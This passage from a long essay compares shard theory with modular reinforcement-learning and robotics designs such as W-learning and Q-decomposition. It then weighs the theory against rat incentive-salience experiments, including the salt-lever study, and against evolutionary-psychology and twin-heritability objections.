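| **Follow the road** | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| **Avoid obstacles** | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The vehicle goes slightly left, which neither behavior ranks first. If obstacle avoidance overrode road-following, the vehicle would turn hard left and leave the road. Rosenblatt's system could also change the weights during a journey. When the weights depend on the situation, his arbiter computes the gated sum but picks the highest total instead of using a softmax. The votes, however, came from separate programs that engineers had chosen and combined.

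### Modules that learn what actions are worth

Later systems replaced hand-written votes with learned ones. Each module has its own reward, such as one for food and another for safety, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is module $i$'s estimate of the return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

In W-learning, which Mark Humphrys developed in the mid-1990s, the module with the most to lose takes control. If module $i$ prefers action $a_i$ but the agent takes action $a_k$, the module's loss is about

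$$W_i(s) \approx Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a_k)$$

Each module learns this number from occasions when the agent took another module's preferred action. Suppose a mouse's cheese module predicts a value of 10 for running forward and 9 for hiding first, while its cat module predicts −20 for running and −1 for hiding. The cheese module would lose 1 if the mouse hid, and the cat module would lose 19 if it ran, so the mouse hides. Pope and Turner's shards have no built-in measure of what they stand to lose. A shard's strength reflects past reinforcement, so a shard could bid strongly for something that hardly matters on this occasion. W-learning is poor at compromise, because the agent always takes the winning module's top-ranked action. If one of a toddler's modules ranked drinking her juice highest and the other ranked visiting her friend highest, she would never carry the juice to her friend.

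Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described a method in 2003, called Q-decomposition, that does allow compromise. Each module reports its values for all the actions, and an arbiter takes the action with the highest sum:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

This works only if the modules learn the right values. Suppose a mouse stands where three corridors meet, with a piece of cheese two steps down each one. Each of three modules gets a reward of 10 for a different piece, and each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 10%. Suppose also that each module learns as though it alone will control the mouse after the current step.

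If the mouse steps into the first corridor, it can reach the first module's cheese on the second step, so that module assigns the move a value of 9. The other two modules each assign it 7.29, which assumes that the mouse turns back at once and reaches their cheese on the fourth step. The sum is 23.58. If the mouse stands still for a step, it can reach any one module's cheese on the third step, so each module assigns a value of 8.1 and the sum is 24.3. The mouse therefore stands still. The sums are the same at the next step, so it never moves.

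Russell and Zimdars address this problem by having each module learn from what the whole agent actually does next. Standing still forever brings no cheese, so its value falls toward zero and the mouse sets off. They showed that modules using this rule can together learn the best policy for the sum of their rewards.

The result matters for any account in which shards favor plans because of where they lead. If each shard predicted outcomes as though it would stay in charge, a person could get stuck like the mouse. The shared world model that Pope and Turner assume may avoid this, if it also predicts what the person's other shards will make them do. Udell's applicant who turns down law school needs such predictions. The mouse example also supports Kulveit's complaint about vocabulary, since someone who searched only for "shards" probably wouldn't find the problem or the remedy.

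### Skills that come out of training

In all these robot and module designs, a person decides how to divide up the agent. Shards are supposed to come out of training without anyone planning them, so methods that discover skills are a fairer comparison.

A common way to learn options is to give the agent subsidiary tasks, such as reaching a doorway that many routes pass through, and have it learn one option for each. Someone, or some program, still has to choose the tasks. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published option-critic, a method that learns the options and their stopping rules from the main reward alone. Without extra incentives, options learned this way often degenerate, so that either they stop after nearly every step or one option runs for the whole task.

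That counts against the idea that a single reward naturally produces several distinct skills. It isn't strong evidence against shards, though, because an option that takes over can contain a large network, and that network might have several shards.

Explicit skills can still be worth building. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and Rabbat, 2025) presents a way to train agents with options 25 times faster than existing hierarchical methods. Agents trained this way on 20 billion frames of NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, did significantly better than flat agents, which have no separate level for choosing skills. But the researchers built the division between levels into the agents, so the result shows that the division is useful, not whether an ordinary network would develop it.

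A December 2025 paper by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues addresses that question more directly. They first trained a network to predict sequences of behavior in grid worlds and simulated-robot tasks, then trained a second network to control the first by changing its internal activations. The second network learned a set of controllers, each of which produced a meaningful stretch of behavior and came with a learned rule for when to stop. The controllers act on activations, as steering vectors do, and each runs until its stopping rule ends it, as an option does. The first network evidently contained something that could be steered one skill at a time, but dividing its behavior into skills took a second network trained for that purpose.

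The multiplicative policies of Peng and colleagues, which controlled the simulated T-Rex, blend several skills at once. Each simple policy came to specialize in a movement, without being assigned one, as the simulated body learned to imitate recorded motions. But the researchers fixed the number of policies in advance and gave only the gates information about the current goal. The simple policies received only the state of the body, so they had to learn movements useful for many goals.

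### How the designs compare with shards

| | Who or what divides the agent | What acts at one moment | When a part stops | Reward | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Options** | Designer or training | One option | Its own stopping rule | One for all, or one each | Separate or partly shared |
| **Subsumption** | Designer | Lower layers, unless a higher one overrides them | Override runs out | None | None learned |
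| **Rosenblatt's voting** | Designer | All behaviors, summed | No rule | None for the whole system | Separate programs |
| **W-learning** | Designer | The module with most to lose | When another has more to lose | One each | Separate |
| **Q-decomposition** | Designer | All modules, summed | No rule | One each | Separate |
| **Multiplicative policies** | Training, into a fixed number | All policies, multiplied | No rule | One for all | A separate output for each policy |
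| **Shards** | Training, into an unknown number | All active shards | When the context changes | One for all | One network, no marked boundaries |

The last two columns separate shards most clearly from the modules of W-learning and Q-decomposition. A Q-decomposition module's reward specifies what the module is for, but a shard has no reward of its own, and its weights may also serve other shards. Millidge, in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), thought that transformers might form separable circuits more readily than older image networks, because each transformer layer adds its output to a running total instead of transforming everything that came before. At the time, he knew of almost no internal studies of reasonably large networks trained by reinforcement learning that could settle the matter.

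### A toddler in a hallway

Stopping rules affect behavior in a way an observer could see. Suppose a toddler is walking down a hallway to get juice and passes an opening where she can see her friend. At each step along the opening, she can keep walking or turn in.

If she works by options, she is running "fetch juice", which stops only when she has the juice, so she walks past however wide the opening is. If she works by blended shards, her juice-shard might bid 4 for walking on, while her friend-shard bids 2 for turning in as long as the friend is in sight. Her probability of turning in is then $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%, at each step. She turns in 12% of the time if the opening is one step wide, but about 47% of the time if it is five steps wide, because she has five chances to be distracted.

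Now suppose she has gone into the room, but her friend has left by another door. With a "visit friend" option, she would keep looking until she found the friend or the option's stopping rule applied. If the friend-shard responds only to the sight of the friend, its gate closes and she goes back to fetching juice.

A designer could remove most of this difference by changing either the option or the shard. Sutton, Precup and Singh also considered agents that interrupt an option when a better one becomes available. If the toddler reconsidered her option at every step, she could be distracted too. A shard whose gate stayed open once she had started toward her friend would make her as persistent as an option would.

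An agent that reconsiders at every step still runs only one option at a time. That is why the toddler in the earlier example carried her juice to her friend much less often when one shard decided alone. A designer could fix this by adding a third option for carrying the juice over. Adding combined options is easy with two skills, but ten skills can be combined in 1,013 ways that use more than one. An agent that blends skills can produce all these combinations with ten gates, although many of the combinations will be useless.

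### What is left for shard theory to add

Of these designs, multiplicative policies match shards most closely. They specialize through training and can all act at once, and the context determines how much each one counts. Q-decomposition is a better model of shards that favor actions because of their predicted results, but its modules need separate rewards. Options are a weaker match than the commenter's comparison suggests, because normally only one runs at a time.

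A shard is therefore not a new kind of mechanism. Ngo thought a more useful version of the theory would study subagents built from simpler subagents and heuristics, with more goal-directed ones at higher levels. He noted that this idea is also old, and mentioned the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Shard theory adds predictions about networks that nobody designed to have modules. After the maze experiments, Turner listed some of its claims in a reply that appears in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*. Besides the familiar claims about context and past reinforcement, he included the claim that each goal consists of smaller circuits that researchers can manipulate separately. An engineer who builds a Q-decomposition agent doesn't need such predictions because they already know the agent's goals.

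Fabien Roger doubted that even this was a distinct prediction. He compared Pope and Turner's model to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo has a value network, which estimates how good a position is, and shard theory seemed to him to replace it with a bunch of shards. But a single value network can also learn to respond differently in different contexts. He asked whether shards are just a way of describing any such network in terms people can understand, or a claim about which kind of network it is.

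Turner's claim about separate circuits commits shard theory to a particular kind of network. A value network could respond to context through circuits so entangled that changing its response to cheese would also change its response to everything else. Such a network could loosely be described as having shards, but researchers could not manipulate its goals separately.

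## Shards and cue-triggered wanting in animals and people

Pope and Turner offered shard theory primarily as an account of human values. By then, neuroscientists had spent decades studying something that looks much like a donut-shard, which the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call incentive salience. When an animal learns that a cue goes with a reward, the cue itself becomes attractive. It catches the animal's attention, draws the animal closer and triggers a burst of desire for the reward.

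Berridge and Robinson call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from liking, the pleasure of getting the reward, and from ordinary wanting, which rests on a judgment about how good the outcome would be. All three are usually directed at the same things, but a person with an addiction can feel an intense pull toward a drug that they no longer enjoy much and have sincerely decided to give up. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson argued that the brain chemical dopamine produces this pull, but not the pleasure or the learning.

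### Bursts of pressing and gnawed levers

Pavlovian-instrumental transfer is a standard experiment for measuring wanting in rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for sugar. Separately, it learns that a certain cue, such as a sound, comes before free sugar. When the experimenter then plays the sound with the lever available, the rat presses in a burst. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes a version in which cues lasted about 30 seconds and some rats received amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, directly into a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. The drug made the bursts larger from the first time the cue appeared. It did not change how much the rats pressed between cues, or during a cue that had never predicted sugar.

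A sugar-shard would behave much the same way. The sound brings sugar to mind, which activates the shard, and the shard bids for the action that used to produce sugar. If amphetamine multiplies the shard's gate, it has no effect while the gate is at zero.

Sign-tracking fits less well. In these experiments, a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a cup somewhere else, whether or not the rat presses the lever. When the lever appears, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the cup, while others, called sign-trackers, run to the lever and sniff and gnaw it. A food-shard that used a world model would send the rat to the cup.

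David and Harriet Williams reported in 1969 that pigeons kept pecking a lighted key even when each peck cancelled the grain that would otherwise have come. The birds seem to have pecked because the light signalled grain, regardless of what pecking led to. This is evidence against the explanation that food sometimes arrived just after the rat had touched the lever, and so reinforced touching it by accident.

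Rats of both types learn that the lever predicts food, but according to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, the burst of dopamine moves from the food to the lever only in sign-trackers. This counts against the popular view that dopamine simply signals errors in predicting reward, because the burst should then move in both types. But the two types don't differ completely in how they depend on dopamine. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports that one type of dopamine receptor is necessary for learning either behavior, and a second type only for learning to sign-track.

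A donut-shard has much in common with this kind of wanting. The sight of a donut activates it, a full stomach presumably weakens it, and it can push someone toward eating a donut they would, on reflection, rather not eat. Pope and Turner also don't require the donut to be pleasant. In their account, reward is whatever signal strengthens the computations that preceded it, so a shard could keep pushing a person toward something they had stopped enjoying.

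### The salt lever

Both theories can explain why a cue for sugar attracts a rat. Robinson and Berridge (2013; Mike Robinson, not Terry), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue for something disgusting. They trained 12 rats with three levers. When one lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, a tube then squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

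After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of severe sodium deficiency. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so this state was new to them. The next day, the salt lever appeared again, but no salt followed. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. Most of the rats also licked their lips or paws near the end of the cue, as rats do when something tastes good.

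The rats tasted the salt again only afterward, and they now liked it. Five days later, when they had regained their sodium balance, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime. Rats that had been sign-trackers in an earlier screening reacted no differently from those that had been goal-trackers.

The experiment used only twelve rats, but the effect was large, and it agrees with experiments going back to the 1960s in which salt-hungry rats sought out flavors and places they associated with salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to nibble the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rats continued to ignore the third lever.

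Shards built only from past reinforcement have trouble explaining this behavior. The salt had never rewarded these rats, and they had learned only to avoid the lever. Suppose this left them with a shard that bids −2 for approaching it. If sodium deficiency opens the shard's gate wider, the rats should avoid the lever more strongly, and if it closes the gate, they should become indifferent. Neither change would make them run over and gnaw the lever. Some other computation would have to bid for approaching, and no past reward had built one.

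### Rescaling a learned value

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a model that allows for such reversals. They relied on an earlier experiment in which researchers used tones as cues and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Before the injections, only the tone for sugar produced strong firing. Afterward, the tone for salt did too, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state.

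In the model, the wanting that a cue triggers at time $t$ is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t, \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the learned value of the reward immediately ahead, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of what comes later, and $\gamma$ is a discount for delay. The number $\kappa$ represents the body's current state with respect to that reward. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, higher if the animal needs the reward more, and lower if it needs it less. The function $\tilde r$ has two possible forms:

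$$\tilde r = \kappa\, r_t \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = r_t + \log \kappa$$

The multiplying form is for ordinary changes in appetite. If sugar has a learned value of 1.3, a $\kappa$ of 5 raises it to 6.5, and a $\kappa$ of 0.2, perhaps after a large meal, lowers it to 0.26. But $\kappa$ is always positive, so multiplying can't turn a negative value positive. With a $\kappa$ of 5, a salt cue with a learned value of −1.3 would fall to −6.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the adding form for salt, which gives $-1.3 + \log 5$, or about 0.3. The rat approaches the lever at once without relearning, because the learned value is still −1.3 and only $\kappa$ has changed.

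Letting $\kappa$ be negative could also have reversed the sign, but it would have reversed the order of the rewards too. If three salt solutions had values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding the same amount to all three keeps them in order.

The multiplying form closely resembles a shard's gate, and Zhang and colleagues call $\kappa$ a gating parameter. But $\kappa$ affects only the reward immediately ahead, whereas a shard's gate would strengthen the shard's bids for distant sugar as much as its bids for sugar within reach. Suppose one cue predicts a second cue, which predicts sugar worth 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first cue has a value of 9 and the second 10. If amphetamine raises $\kappa$ to 2, the second cue's value rises to 20 while the first cue's stays at 9. Recordings from rats showed a shift of this kind. Neurons in the ventral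 pallidum normally responded most to the first cue, but amphetamine shifted their response toward the second, without increasing their response to the sugar itself.

The model describes the reversal but doesn't explain why sodium deficiency should raise $\kappa$ for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever. Zhang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Dayan and Berridge (2014) offer part of an answer in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. They argue that the rats can't have relied on a stored value of the cue, since every experience of it had been bad, so they must have remembered which taste followed the lever and evaluated that taste anew in their present state. Pope and Turner's world model could supply the memory of the taste, but they would still need to explain where the favorable evaluation came from.

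### What a shard theorist can answer

A defender could say that gates take bodily state as an input. This explains the donut case well enough, because everyone has been both hungry and full around food and could have learned the difference, but it doesn't explain the salt case. In the gate-training rule given earlier, a reward changes the weight on a feature of the context only if that feature is present. Severe sodium deficiency was never present during training, so its weight stayed at its starting value. The rats would approach the lever only if that weight was already favorable, which would make it inborn, or if the new state resembled one they had learned about.

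In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's motivational systems, considers whether the rats' earlier experience resembled the experiment. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and their food probably tasted slightly salty. They could have learned that salty things are good at such times, then generalized to a much stronger need and a much stronger taste. If so, a purely learned shard could still explain their behavior. Researchers could test this by raising rats whose sodium never ran even slightly low.

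Byrnes thinks an inborn circuit is more likely. On his account, the brain learns to predict bodily events, such as an imminent salty taste, and sends the predictions to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Inborn circuits there respond to each prediction according to what the body needs. The salt lever produced the same prediction before and after the injections, but the inborn response to it changed from negative to positive.

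The account has to explain why rats sometimes do need to experience a reward in a new state, such as thirst, before they work harder for it. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. The rats were later tested when they were thirsty instead of hungry, and neither device delivered anything. They pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar-water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. We would expect this result if the gates are learned.

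The difference may be how close the reward is. The inborn circuits may respond strongly to rewards that are about to arrive and only weakly to distant ones. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. An earlier study by Balleine supports this explanation. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got near the stalls.

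This is probably the best explanation of the salt rats, but it requires a change to shard theory. Pope and Turner already assume inborn reward circuits that respond to bodily need, since their example is a circuit that rewards a *hungry* baby for tasting sugar. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* likewise models sodium appetite by making reward depend on how far the body is from its normal balance. But a reward for tasting salt can't explain behavior that comes before the taste. The inborn circuit must also respond to the prediction of salt and immediately influence what the rat does.

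A shard theorist could call this response a reward too. The sight of the lever would then bring salt to mind, the circuit would produce reward, and within a second or so the reward would strengthen any thought of approaching. That is hard to rule out, but it makes the reinforcement theory much less predictive, since nobody could have worked out from the rats' past rewards that they would want the lever. So the defense succeeds only by giving up the claim that every value traces back to past reinforcement, which LawrenceC had identified as the way shard theory is stricter than its rivals. The rest of the theory can survive, because a shard partly supplied by genes could still be active only in certain contexts and push decisions in a particular direction.

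It is unclear whether dopamine caused the change in the rats' behavior. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt cue and sodium deficiency together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens and several connected regions. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. That study measured appetite for salt, not attraction to a cue, so it weakens the dopamine account without refuting it.

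### Bids in the brain of a lamprey

The commenter who likened shard bidding to a lamprey's brain quoted Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain* on how this parasitic fish chooses what to do. Small regions of its pallium, which corresponds to the human cerebral cortex, specialize in behaviors such as tracking prey, fleeing or attaching to a rock. Each region sends a bid to the striatum, part of a group of structures called the basal ganglia. The bid is stronger when the fish's surroundings and internal state make the behavior more useful, so a nearby predator produces a strong bid for fleeing. The basal ganglia hold back all behaviors by default and release only the one with the strongest bid.

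The commenter thought that Pope and Turner might have rediscovered this independently, and that this made shard theory more likely to be correct. The resemblance is weak support, because many systems that choose among actions need some way to compare them. Rosenblatt's self-driving vehicle also had modules that voted. The resemblance is also limited, because the lamprey's bids are for whole behaviors and only one wins, whereas summed bids allow compromises.

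The comparison also doesn't support shard theory's claim that reward builds shards, which the salt rats put in doubt. A lamprey may well learn when to flee, but Guyenet's account of how bids compete doesn't require reward to have built the bidders. If anything, regions that respond to the body's internal state through inherited wiring are closer to what Byrnes proposes.

### Top-down influences in people

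In *shard theory is it true for humans*, Rishika Bose, a recent graduate in cognitive science, compared each of LawrenceC's nine theses of shard theory with human psychology. She found that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, the learning of associations between cues, actions and rewards. She mainly objected that conditioning is only one kind of learning, and that shard theory neglects top-down influences such as conscious plans and deliberately directed attention.

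Bose describes an experiment that shows bottom-up influence in people. Brian Anderson and colleagues asked participants to find circles of particular colors, some of which earned them money. The colors that had earned money later captured participants' attention, and did so more in people who released more dopamine. People can also direct their own attention, for example by deciding to concentrate on a lecture. Bose cites research that attributes this to a different brain network, which the bottom-up network can interrupt, for example if the room starts to smell of smoke.

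She doubts that reward can control whether a person is conscious of something. LawrenceC's example seems to require this, since the juice-shard in it brings up memories of juice. Anderson's result weakens this objection. If past rewards can affect which circle a person notices, they might also affect which memory comes to mind, although the experiment did not test memories.

Bose also objects to LawrenceC's example of a health-shard that steers someone away from a candy store. She says that if a health-shard's plans were certain to win, nobody would need to diet. This is true, but shard theorists don't say that these plans always win, and they would expect a candy-shard to sometimes overpower a health-shard.

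Her point about other people is harder to answer. Humans imitate one another from infancy, and she thinks most of the concepts behind their long-term plans come from what they have seen or heard from others, not from their own rewards. Pope and Turner had left imitation and culture out of their story of the baby. They could easily explain why someone who reads that the mushrooms in their basket are deadly will throw them away, although no mushroom has ever made them ill. The warning changes the person's world model, and an existing shard against dying then leads them to discard the mushrooms. It is less obvious how to explain someone who reads a book about factory farming and comes to care about chickens within a weekend. Older shards for kindness or for the approval of friends might explain the change, but nobody has shown that they would be enough.

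## Evolved desires and learned shards

Whether learning can account for all of a person's shards depends partly on what genes can build into a brain. Turner took the word "shard" in shard theory's name from *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an essay on evolution by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky asked why people want so many different things when natural selection favored only one, the spread of genes. He answered that "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

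### Why people don't just want descendants

Natural selection favors inclusive fitness, which is roughly how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Hardly anyone pursues this. People use condoms and eat candy that does them no good.

Yudkowsky thinks a creature that cared only about fitness is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would eat to avoid starving and leaving no descendants, and it would give up fatty food if it learned that fat had become harmful. He gives two main reasons why no such creature evolved: selection makes small changes to existing designs and cannot rebuild a brain from scratch, and animals had to behave sensibly long before any brain could work out the consequences. An animal that eats fat in autumn may survive the winter and breed in spring. It can't foresee this, but it doesn't need to if its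 genes make fat taste good. When early humans became able to plan, they planned how to get things they already found rewarding.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, had made the underlying argument earlier in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), which describes organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. Selection cannot respond to a single act by one person. Over many generations, it built mechanisms that, together with a person's surroundings, now cause behavior. If Susan salts her eggs, the questions to ask are what salt preference she inherited, if any, and how it suited the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. It is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

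Some of these mechanisms may pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides think it is probably impossible to build fitness itself into a computational system as a goal. Yudkowsky disagrees, but his explanation of human desires doesn't depend on who is right, because all three accept that no such goal evolved.

Pope and Turner view reward in the same way, with reinforcement in place of selection. Both processes keep whatever worked in past situations, and what they produce keeps operating when the situation changes. People eat cheap chocolate for much the same reason that the maze network went to an empty corner. But the comparison supports only the conclusion that the product needn't share the "goal" of the process, not that reinforcement produces the same kind of drives as selection. Selection changes genes from one generation to the next, while reinforcement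 changes a single brain many times a day in response to that individual's own life. Pope himself has argued that evolution is a bad analogy for AI.

The two accounts also differ on what people inherit. Tooby and Cosmides see the mind as a collection of specialized mechanisms that evolved for recurring problems such as choosing a mate, learning a language and cooperating, rather than as a general-purpose learner. On this view, people raised very differently should share most of their basic drives and differ mainly in how they satisfy them. Pope and Turner think genes mostly supply crude reward circuits and a way of learning from them, as in the story of the baby and the juice. A person whose life never included the relevant rewards could then lack a value entirely.

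Yudkowsky's view is closer to Pope and Turner's than the phrase "shards of desire" suggests. In his essay, genes make fatty food rewarding, and the animal learns which prey is tastiest. However, his list of evolved rewards includes not only eating and sex but also helping siblings, forming strong alliances and discovering important truths. It is much less clear what inborn circuit could detect an alliance than how a taste bud can detect sugar.

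### Could genes make people afraid of death?

Two months before the main shard theory essay, Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argued that genes can't directly build most of these more abstract drives. His main example is the fear of death, and the argument runs as follows:

1. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to build a circuit that is active when a person thinks about death and inactive otherwise.
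2. The circuit would need a connection to the neurons that represent death.
3. People learn the concept of death. Which neurons come to represent it depends on their experience and on the nearly random wiring their cortex started with.
4. Genes can't specify a connection to particular neurons when nothing has yet settled which neurons those will be.
5. So genes can't directly build a fear of death.

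Turner thinks the same is true of circuits that would detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, being scammed or someone's status. He compares the problem to one faced by a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the programmer can't write code to find the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where in the network it will be.

The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in predictable places, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces and connect it to a circuit that produces reward.

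The argument depends mostly on its third step. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the salt-hungry rats relied on inborn circuits, argues similarly in a reply to Miller (2022) in *The heritability of human values*. He grants that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the millimeter. But he doubts that it involves the same individual neurons in everyone, since some cultures may have two concepts of death and small children have none.

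Turner argues against the idea that genes could find the concept of a person by its approximate location, at a predictable distance from the areas that process edges and shapes. The brain's functional areas develop very differently in people blind from birth, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does, so a circuit that checks this location either does little or doesn't exist. This is good evidence against a fixed location, but genes might find a concept in some other way.

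Turner has changed his mind several times about how likely that is. He first put the chance at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to Ngo, and lowered it to 3% after reading about the pecking of newly hatched chicks. The pecking looks inborn, but one researcher had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. In October 2024 he raised the chance to 30% because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial networks so that what they learn from chosen data ends up in a chosen part of the network. If genes can similarly influence where the cortex stores what it learns, they might be able to target roughly the right area.

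### Finding a concept without its address

One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that genes could identify a concept by examples. Genes might encode a few rough images of trees, then connect a circuit to whichever neuron in the developed brain responds to them most strongly. For death, the examples could include what follows a serious illness, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what happens to others that leaves them powerless. Turner replied that several of these are abstract concepts themselves and would be just as hard for genes to find. Pope added that children often have to learn from others that death isn't a long sleep, whereas an inborn aversion should appear as soon as they grasp the concept. He thinks people would dislike death without a special circuit, since dying would prevent them from getting almost everything else they want.

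Another suggestion was that a simple detector could stand in for the concept until the brain has learned it. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always a parent. This crude detector keeps the chick near its parent until its brain has learned to recognize that parent. If the first large moving thing is a human or a glider, the chick follows that instead. People's tendency to feel no attraction to those they grew up with may work similarly. It usually prevents incest but can fail when siblings grow up apart, which suggests that the brain uses childhood familiarity as a stand-in for kinship.

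Pope and Turner accept imprinting because the detector responds only to what the chick senses. Turner has more trouble with drives that have no obvious sensory sign. He said he got stuck whenever he tried to imagine a simple signal that would reliably identify being cheated. His difficulty is understandable, since successful cheating gives no sign, but failing to think of a signal is only modest evidence that none exists.

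The fear of snakes and spiders illustrates how little might need to be inborn. According to one commenter, later research favors a bias in the visual system over the hardwired fear that evolutionary psychologists once proposed. The bias would make people pay extra attention to snake-like and spider-like shapes, giving them more chances to learn to fear these animals. That would fit shard theory well, since genes would influence what people come to fear without encoding the fear itself.

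Kulveit's more fundamental objection is that organisms found food, avoided danger and reproduced long before any animal had a cortex, so their genes already specified complex goals in the body's chemistry and control systems. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict signals from inside the body along with everything else. On this view, genes don't need to locate the concept of a dangerous stranger, because the cortex learns that certain thoughts go with a racing heart, and the old fear circuits respond whenever those thoughts arise. Kulveit says anyone can test this by imagining a menacing person with a weapon.

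Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked how anyone knows that they respond to abstract concepts. Imagining the armed stranger doesn't answer this, because the fear could be entirely learned. But the salt-hungry rats' immediate attraction to the lever is some evidence for Kulveit's mechanism. If Kulveit is right, Turner's argument still shows that genes can't wire a circuit to a concept in advance, but not that they can influence a learned concept only through reward.

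### Twins and the blank slate

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory revives the blank slate, the view that experience writes nearly everything in the mind. His evidence in *The heritability of human values* came mostly from studies of twins. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so a common estimate doubles the difference between the two correlations:

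$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If a political attitude has a correlation of 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 0.4. Miller cites a figure of about 0.4 for political values in general. He also cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that average heritability was 0.49 and that the shared family environment typically had negligible effects. Religious belief, food preferences and attitudes to dishonesty are partly heritable.

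The charge surprised Pope. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values, and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors faced no pressure to evolve a circuit for algebra. People may inherit better settings for learning in the brain regions that end up doing mathematics, or slightly different rules for how neurons initially connect. He expects similar explanations for heritable biases.

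Miller also argued that if experience took over after birth, heritability should fall with age. For intelligence it rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and he reports rises for some other traits. Byrnes finds this unsurprising. Suppose Alice has inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she never hears such ideas in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to encounter these ideas and adopt them. Her genes then predict her politics better at 40 than at 10, although she learned every opinion she holds. Byrnes therefore holds, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, both that personality depends heavily on genes and that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives.

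These replies work, so we can't use heritability figures to decide between inherited drives and learned shards. The two sides are also often explaining different things. Miller is explaining broad traits, such as conservatism or extraversion, while the values Pope and Turner are explaining include particular likings, such as Byrnes's fondness for Ghirardelli chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbor Dani. Nobody thinks there is a gene for each of these likings. Genes can affect how much someone enjoys sweet things, while experience determines which chocolate they crave.

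Miller also argued that if genes can't build a fear of death because they can't locate it in the adult brain, they couldn't build a heart or a spine either. This one fails because a heart develops by much the same process in everyone, whereas the neurons that represent death differ from person to person. Turner's argument is about how a brain develops, and he agrees that evolution selected people who tend to avoid dying.

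Miller made a stronger argument when he separated two kinds of blank slate. One concerns mechanisms, and he conceded that shard theory includes some inborn ones. The other is a failure to use evolution to work out what a mind is for, and he thought shard theory had this fault more strongly. Pope and Turner explain values by past rewards, so they need to know what people find rewarding from birth, and they can't learn that from the sugar circuit they invented. Byrnes guesses that a description of the real reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, against millions or billions for an adult's desires, and he wouldn't call the circuits crude. Evolutionary psychologists have spent decades proposing what those circuits might contain.

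### Telling the accounts apart

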